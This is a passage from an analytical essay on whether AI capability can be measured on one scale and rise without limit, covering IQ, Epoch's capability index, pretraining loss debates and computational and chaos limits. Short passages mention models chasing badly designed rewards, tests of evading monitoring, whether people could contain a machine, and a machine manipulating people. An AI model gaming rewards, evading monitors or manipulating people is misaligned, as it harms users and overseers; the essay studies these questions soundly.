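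Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated but help one another develop. A child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words, for example, and a larger vocabulary helps with reasoning. Suppose each of two abilities ends up at its own natural level plus half the level of the other. If the natural levels are unrelated and vary equally among children, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

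All three explanations predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone do not show which is right. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists treat g as a unified capacity, while pluralists see it as a useful summary that may not correspond to anything in the mind.

### From differences among people to amounts in a machine

The three explanations have different consequences for premise 3. If people have a single underlying capacity and engineers could build its equivalent, increasing it should raise every ability. On Thomson's account, there would be no single capacity to increase, and improving one process would help only with the tasks that use it. On van der Maas's account, a gain in one ability would raise only the other abilities that it helped to develop. This is close to Chalmers's version of the argument, in which programming ability amplifies itself and other abilities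 rise with it.

Even proof that g is a single capacity in people would not show that a machine could have more of it. Factor analysis can detect only what varies among the people tested. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has a human brain and has learned a language. Nobody could pass the tests without these, but they contribute little to differences in g.

General intelligence can be compared to car performance. Engine power, acceleration and top speed tend to rise together, so factor analysis would probably find a general factor of car performance. That factor would describe real differences between cars, but however high a car scored on it, the car still couldn't fly like a helicopter.

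In *General capability* (2026), an essay on measuring AI, Lewis attributes the success of g to the similarity of human brains. He expects the common factor would be much weaker if people took tests designed for AI models, or if AI models took IQ tests. Legg and Hutter share Bostrom's concern that a program could do well on IQ tests with special-purpose methods and little else.

The IQ scale also stops making sense far above the human range. By convention, the average IQ is 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation is 15. Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would be about 424 standard deviations above average. On a normal distribution, the highest of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above it, with an IQ of about 195, and there is nobody to compare a higher score with.

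### Why "exponential" depends on the units

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds, we would not know how far apart they were. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An *interval scale* also has equal units, so a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same size as one from 30°C to 40°C. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one length is twice another.

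Lewis argues that we have no interval scale for AI capability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first pupil is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. The score measures correct answers on a ratio scale, but correct answers are only a rough guide to mathematical ability.

The shape of a growth curve means little unless the scale has equal units. The table shows three ways to score the same four AI models, released a year apart.

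| Scoring method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steady |
| 2 to the power of the score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Exponential |
| Base-2 logarithm of the score | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | Slowing |

All three methods put the models in the same order. If we can measure only their order, we can't say which trend is the true one. The same applies to Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months. On a different scale that preserves the order, intelligence could approach a finite limit.

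Lewis gives an example from METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to the time horizon, the upgrade was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. If capability is measured in doublings of the time horizon, the upgrade was an advance of about 1.3 doublings.

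Lewis thinks the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what most people mean by capability. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in time horizons might reflect how much people slow down on harder tasks, while AI improves at a steady rate.

He allows that time could be the right measure. If it is, a mathematics student must also be many orders of magnitude better than a child, and a machine could be 1,000 times better than the average person but still far worse than the best. Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold of two to three orders of magnitude above human level would then be much less impressive than it sounds.

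Statistical models do not solve the problem. The research group Epoch converts test scores into a capability index by assuming an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% can count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis finds that other reasonable curves would leave the broad trend much the same. But if the curve can have a different shape for each test, the data determine only the order of capability levels, not the distances between them.

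Sometimes even the ranking of two models is uncertain. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, compares two models on a set of mathematics problems. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while the other solved 60% and 5%.

Some abilities have natural units. In a game, a player's strength can be defined so that doubling it doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis replies that most of life is not a contest between players, so this doesn't give us a scale for general intelligence. But the argument about dominance is about a contest. Odds of winning would be a better measure for it than general intelligence, provided that contests don't work like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, nobody can repeat a struggle for control of the world enough times to measure the odds.

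### Replies to Lewis

One online reader of Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another said that steady growth in Epoch's index and exponential growth in time horizons are the same progress in different units, much as Lewis had said about the two graphs. Their agreement supports his point that the word "exponential" describes the chosen measure as well as the AI.

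Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because money has real units and people care about it directly. A commenter agreed that revenue is a good measure but noted that, on current trends, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Extending a trend too far can produce an absurd forecast even when the measure has real units.

One commenter questioned whether any scale could meet Lewis's standard, arguing that even temperature has no obviously correct units. A thermometer based on gas and one based on electrical conductivity can agree at 0°C and 100°C but differ elsewhere, and one could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvins is the same size of step as going from 100 to 1,000. Scientists choose a scale because it helps them predict things, and they keep checking whether it does.

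This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a measure is useless unless it captures the true amount of intelligence. But the temperature scale is justified by laws that connect temperature to many other quantities. Lewis hopes that intelligence might one day have a similar theory, and suggests it could start from the regular way AI models' prediction errors fall with more computing power. Without such a theory, a capability score can still help predict particular results, such as whether a model will finish a given piece of work, but we cannot use it to say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

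## What measurements of AI systems show

A capability score can be useful even if its units are not equal, as long as the abilities it summarises tend to rise together. Researchers can test this by comparing AI models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. If a model's rank on one benchmark did not help predict its rank on another, a single score would be useless.

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on more than a dozen benchmarks, two at a time. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in the same order. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same field.

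### How the capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines these results into one number per model. This is difficult mainly because few models take the same tests. Early models would get nothing right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, while recent ones would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, links the tests using models that took several of them. In the same way, a school could compare two classes that sat different exams if enough pupils sat both.

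The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where:

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability.
- σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

When a model's capability equals the difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. When its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, its predicted score is 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

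The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They started every capability and difficulty at 0, then adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The researchers therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum.

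The formula has a version of premise 4 built into it, since a model with a higher C must have a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The predictions are fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for 81% of the variation between models on average. They would be poor if one model often beat another on some tests and lost to it on others.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

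As a better test of the index, the researchers used it to predict METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit it. They fitted a line to some models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. So the index contains information about general performance that most individual tests lack.

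Epoch AI's index still depends on a choice of weights. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect count it twice, although the questions were the same. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field.

The index would also work poorly for people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single value of C could place an average person above such a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions. The good fit is therefore evidence that AI models find similar tasks hard, but not that a single number can measure the ability of every mind.

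### How much one factor explains

Researchers have also analyzed AI models' test scores the way psychologists analyze people's. Some use factor analysis, and others use *principal component analysis*, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum is the first component, and its share of the variation shows how well a single number can summarize a model's scores.

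The share depends on how many tests there are and how strongly they correlate. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

An index built from five unrelated tests would still capture 20% of the variance in their scores, while one built from five tests that all correlate with each other at 0.875 would capture 90%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first component explained 90% of the variation in their scores. For people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically explains only 40–60%.

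Larger and more varied collections of benchmark scores give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the capability index's data, but only for benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

| Analysis | Tests | First factor or component | What is left over |
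|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% | A second component (7%) with school mathematics and coding at one end, and harder mathematics and science at the other |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 75% | No clear second factor |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023 | About half | A borderline second component, "Claudiness" |

A model scores high on "Claudiness" if it is good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it matches what Anthropic is known to have worked on.

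Earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one, which explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such results differ because researchers include different tests and models.

A strong first factor may also partly reflect the choice of tests. The 156-model study attributes its result partly to a fault in current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing under different names. One factor also does not always explain every correlation between scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single general factor, but among models with the same general ability, those that did better on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of resisting popular falsehoods.

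### Why the scores rise together

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose four models released in one year score either 10 or 20 in mathematics and either 10 or 20 in writing, with one model for each combination. Their mathematics scores don't help predict their writing scores. If four more models are released in each of the next two years, scoring 10 points higher on both than the previous year's, the two scores correlate at 0.73 across all twelve models, even though they remain uncorrelated within each year.

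Epoch AI acknowledges this effect in its own correlations. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. But the spread of release dates over several years cannot be the whole explanation, because Krakauer also looked at eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and the first component still explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks.

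Models released in the same year can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for scale. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. A factor analysis of the two would find a strong "general factor" that is really age. Similarly, a model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) tends to do better at everything.

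Kearns built a statistical model in which scale affects several capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. The model fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis and had no dominant factor. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than methods that mix scale and capability.

This finding can support the argument from unlimited general intelligence as well as weaken it. If developers can raise nearly every ability by increasing scale, they have something like the dial on which the argument depends, even if no single capacity inside the model corresponds to it. But scale is an input. Many abilities have improved with it so far, but they may not all keep improving at similar rates, and abilities outside the benchmarks may not improve with it.

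Developers also aim at many targets at once. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and AI companies know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores:

- In the *deep* world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and when they do, the model gets better at everything.
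- In the *contingent* world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for all the work.

AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world, but early large language models fit the deep world, because training on ordinary web text let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

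Epoch AI considers "Claudiness" a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data could be stronger evidence, since they would have little reason to buy data for each industry if models picked up every skill by learning the others. But training on that data might improve other skills too.

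One way to tell these possibilities apart would be to test models on something unusual and see whether their scores follow the general factor. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

Progress could be fast and broad even in the contingent world, but Epoch AI thinks it would last only as long as developers had the money and data to sustain it.

### Pachocki's proposal: one number before the tests

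Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most prominent recent case for something like the deep world. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, he proposed that AI companies use a measure based on pretraining loss as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence".

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in the test text, and average the results. A probability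 of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Pretraining loss is also called *log-perplexity*.

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code and described what the models could do at each level. The middle column shows each value as the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct token.

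| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates the intelligence and later methods draw it out. Conversation, reasoning and mathematics all became possible as the models got better at one simple task, without anyone designing a separate module for each. That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by one trick with many uses.

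Progress on this measure has become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

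How much extra intelligence this represents depends on the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows. It must be above zero, because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect reader. On OpenAI's test text, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure, and expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it.

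He also accepts that predicting text is not itself a task people care about, and that companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, could report a comparable score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 base model only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and divided text into tokens in the same way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

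The link between loss and particular abilities is also uncertain. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts on his blog, thezvi, that the mathematical results came when the loss reached about 0.76, but doubts that this shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the time. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki says much the same and doesn't know what will appear next. So even if one number drives all of a model's abilities, we can't yet use it to predict when a model will become good at a particular skill, such as military strategy.

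### Kaplan's reply: the same loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that it leaves out the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely.

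Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the company uses the *Rosetta Stone* method with both internal and external benchmarks. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column gives the values Epoch AI published for its own index.

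| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on the version |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are about 15 points apart on the index, which is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but o1 and o3 both score higher on the index. If companies had agreed to stop at a certain loss, GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before the more capable o3.

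Anthropic's models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their indices are 130, 133 and 140.

Loss and the index agree better when the models are of the same kind. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 do first. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss of the two and scores 10 points higher on the index. Better pretraining raised ability, and so did training for reasoning. Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, and Kaplan's figures show the size of this exception to the link between loss and ability.

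Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, though their scores on Epoch's index rose from about 126 to about 152. The loss began to fall quickly only after GPT-5.2, so pretraining may matter more to current progress than it did during those years.

Kaplan's figures are good evidence against using loss as the only measure of ability, but not against a single scale, because his index is one number, fitted on the assumption that each model has a single level of capability. He and Pachocki disagree mainly about whether to measure before or after the later training.

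The figures show that developers can raise the index in at least two ways. Because the index adds the results together, it cannot show whether both ways improve the same abilities. A model that gained 10 points from better pretraining might have different strengths from one that gained 10 points from practice at mathematics and coding.

Kaplan also worries that if loss became a limit, companies could manipulate it or rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores rather than do what people want. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and independent auditors inside the companies.

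### Where AI ability is uneven

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, measured how well the company's agents do different parts of AI research. Without help, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives results from the same report for broader categories. Between August and October, the agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

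These differences may come partly from the tasks. Monitoring a training run may be easier than coding for people too, in which case the agents' lower coding score doesn't show that they have an unusual profile. A fair comparison with people would need tasks that people find equally hard.

METR's tests come closer to this because they grade tasks by how long they take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

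In one judgement task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The likely explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A computer can run a program or check a mathematical answer within seconds, so a model can practise millions of times. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. The result may take months to appear, and experts may still disagree about it.

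This pattern fits neither of Epoch AI's two worlds perfectly. The general factor is strong enough that a better model is usually better at many things. But a model can become extraordinary at mathematics without a matching gain in judgement, which is hard to explain if one ability governs everything. Someone who believes in the deep world could reply that judgement does improve with general ability, only more slowly, and that METR's tests were too hard to detect the early gains. Models score zero if none of their designs is useful, however close they came.

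### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

OpenAI's agents have improved on longer tasks as well as shorter ones. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. The gap between the two rates barely changed in percentage points, from 10 to 11, but it shrank in relative terms, with the rate on the shorter tasks falling from 1.8 times the rate on the longer ones to 1.3 times.

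Gaps between benchmark scores can mislead in a similar way. If two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 1 and 3, the index's formula gives a model with a capability of 0 scores of 27% and 5%, a gap of 22 points. At a capability of 2, the scores are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. At 5, they are 98% and 88%, a gap of 10 points. The gap changes although the model's abilities have not become more or less even, so a narrowing gap may mean only that the tests have become too easy.

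Krakauer's figures suggest that AI models' abilities may be becoming less closely correlated. On the four benchmarks he followed over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer suggests that a second factor had appeared, which separates models good at long searches for an answer from models that recall a broad range of facts.

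However, the last period contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result greatly. The best models also scored close to full marks on some of the older benchmarks, which left little variation to correlate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the difference to the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate general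 ability most where they are rising fastest.

No study has yet tracked a wide range of abilities, including ones that nobody trains for, across several generations of models with tests that stay hard enough to distinguish the models. The existing evidence supports only a limited conclusion, which is that AI systems are improving in their weak areas but remain much better at work that computers can check than at work that calls for judgement.

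The danger that the argument describes does not require the gap between a system's abilities to shrink. Suppose that system A, which scored 9 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, improves to 18 and 8. The gap between its scores has grown from 6 points to 10. But if a score of 7 in negotiation is enough to get what its goals require from people, the system has now passed that level.

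## How far ability can rise, and at what cost

AI has improved quickly on most of what researchers measure, but past scores don't show how long the improvement can last. Premise 3 is that people or machines can amplify ability without limit. A *ceiling*, a level that no amount of effort can exceed, could stop them. So could *diminishing returns*, where each further gain takes more effort than the last.

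A task can have a limit on ability that is easy to reach, or no limit but a steeply rising need for computing power. Nobody can do better at noughts and crosses than never losing, and a child can learn to do that in an afternoon. On another task, each extra point of ability might require doubling the computing power. Ability would then have no limit, but a thousandfold increase in computing power would add only about ten points.

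### Physical limits on computation

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. With that much power, a computer at Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

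A brain does much less than Landauer's limit allows. If 100 billion neurons all fired at their top rate of 200 times a second, and each firing sent signals across 5,000 connections, the brain would handle 10¹⁷ signals a second. Real brains handle far fewer, since most neurons are quiet most of the time. Even this generous figure is 70,000 times smaller than Landauer's, although the gap shrinks if each signal is equivalent to many bit operations. A machine can also use more than a brain's 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

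In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out that quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. A one-kilogram computer that could turn all its mass into energy for computing would do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³³ times the generous figure for the brain. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it would run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

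Kelly asked why humans could not already be at the maximum level of intelligence. Humans are far below the maximum in raw computation. Landauer's and Lloyd's limits rule out infinite speed for a machine with finite mass and energy, but they don't show how much ability computation beyond the human level would add.

### Questions that no machine can answer

There are some problems that no computer can solve, however fast it is. Alan Turing published the basic reasoning in 1936. Suppose a program called Checker could always correctly determine whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary itself and does the opposite of the result. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so a program like Checker cannot exist.

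Matthew Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical machine will ever escape this limit. As far as physicists know, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process, even throwing coded particles into a black hole and decoding the radiation that comes out. Exotic hardware might answer some questions faster, as quantum computers can factor large numbers faster, but it could not answer a question that no ordinary computer could ever answer.

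Turing's proof rules out a machine that can answer everything. But if brains are physical too, people have the same limit, so the proof doesn't stop a machine from getting far ahead of them. The proof also concerns a method that could tell whether any program stops, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs do.

The same mathematics might also limit people's defences. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no procedure could decide, for every possible machine, whether people could contain it. Fox replies that the theorem behind their argument does not apply to such traits in general, so such a procedure may still be possible.

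### Problems that take too long

A computer can solve other problems in principle, but only after an impossibly long search. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any combination of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables.

Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more variables in the same time. Replacing a machine that does 10¹⁷ operations a second with Lloyd's computer would add only about 112 variables. If gaining power depended on solving problems like this by exhaustive search, even the best hardware that physics allows would help little.

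About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much a better algorithm could change that. Under their *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Hundreds of studies relied on this hypothesis.

AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations on the same day. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. If that formula were exact, the exponent would be 47% of n for 100 variables and 27% of n for a million. As n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis had said was impossible.

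Large problems remain hard with the new algorithm. By the same formula, a problem with a million variables could still take about e²⁶⁹'⁰⁰⁰ steps. A fast algorithm's running time would grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that whether 3-SAT has such an algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside his field to see immediate consequences.

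The refutation weakens arguments that AI must hit a ceiling because experts believe certain problems are hard. That belief often rested on the hypothesis, and the main evidence for the hypothesis was that people had failed to find a better algorithm. AI systems then found one. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

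A proof that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm would be about exact answers to the worst cases. A delivery company can beat its rivals with a shorter route than theirs, even if it isn't the shortest possible.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Better algorithms cannot supply information that nobody has. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so a forecast soon needs more precise measurements than anyone can make.

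Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. A small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves a disk, and the error widens as the ball travels to the next one. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

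2L/R = 2 × 5/2 = 5.

An initial error of d grows to at least 5ᴺ × d after N bounces. If d is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Turning the formula round gives the number of bounces that a forecaster can predict before the error reaches 2 cm:

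N = log(2 cm / d) / log 5.

A measurement accurate to a millimetre allows a forecast of about two bounces, one accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre about six, and one accurate to an atom's width about twelve. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about four bounces, so the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of precision. At the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics prevents any useful further improvement. More intelligence would not extend the forecast, because the geometry is already simple.

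Weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023) say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than a guess based on the local climate. They accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, and that the averages of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable when its details are not. But a superintelligence could not predict those details once chaos had amplified microscopic uncertainty.

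Limits on prediction do not always limit what can be achieved. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. On LessWrong, a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the calculation does not establish any limit on skill, since the idealised game has no player in it. Another, discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, said that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that did not depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

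*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that a planner can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The essay also argues that if chaos made effective planning impossible, people could not plan either. To show that machines can do little better than people, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world.

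Chaos matters more for precise control of individuals. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, it would be harder for a machine to manipulate a person over a long period. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and predictable processes in people, from molecules to whole societies, and rejects the strong claim that nobody can predict human behaviour far in advance. A manipulator also may not need to predict what any one person will do. For example, a fraudster who sends the same message to a million people only needs to know roughly how many will reply.

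### How much room there is above people

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a machine might have little room to outdo people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting the thirteenth bounce in pinball. A machine may have a lot of room to do better on tasks between these extremes.

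Chess is the clearest example. Players have *Elo ratings*, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is D points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to 0.99. At 0.99, the stronger player might win 98 games out of 100 and draw the other two.

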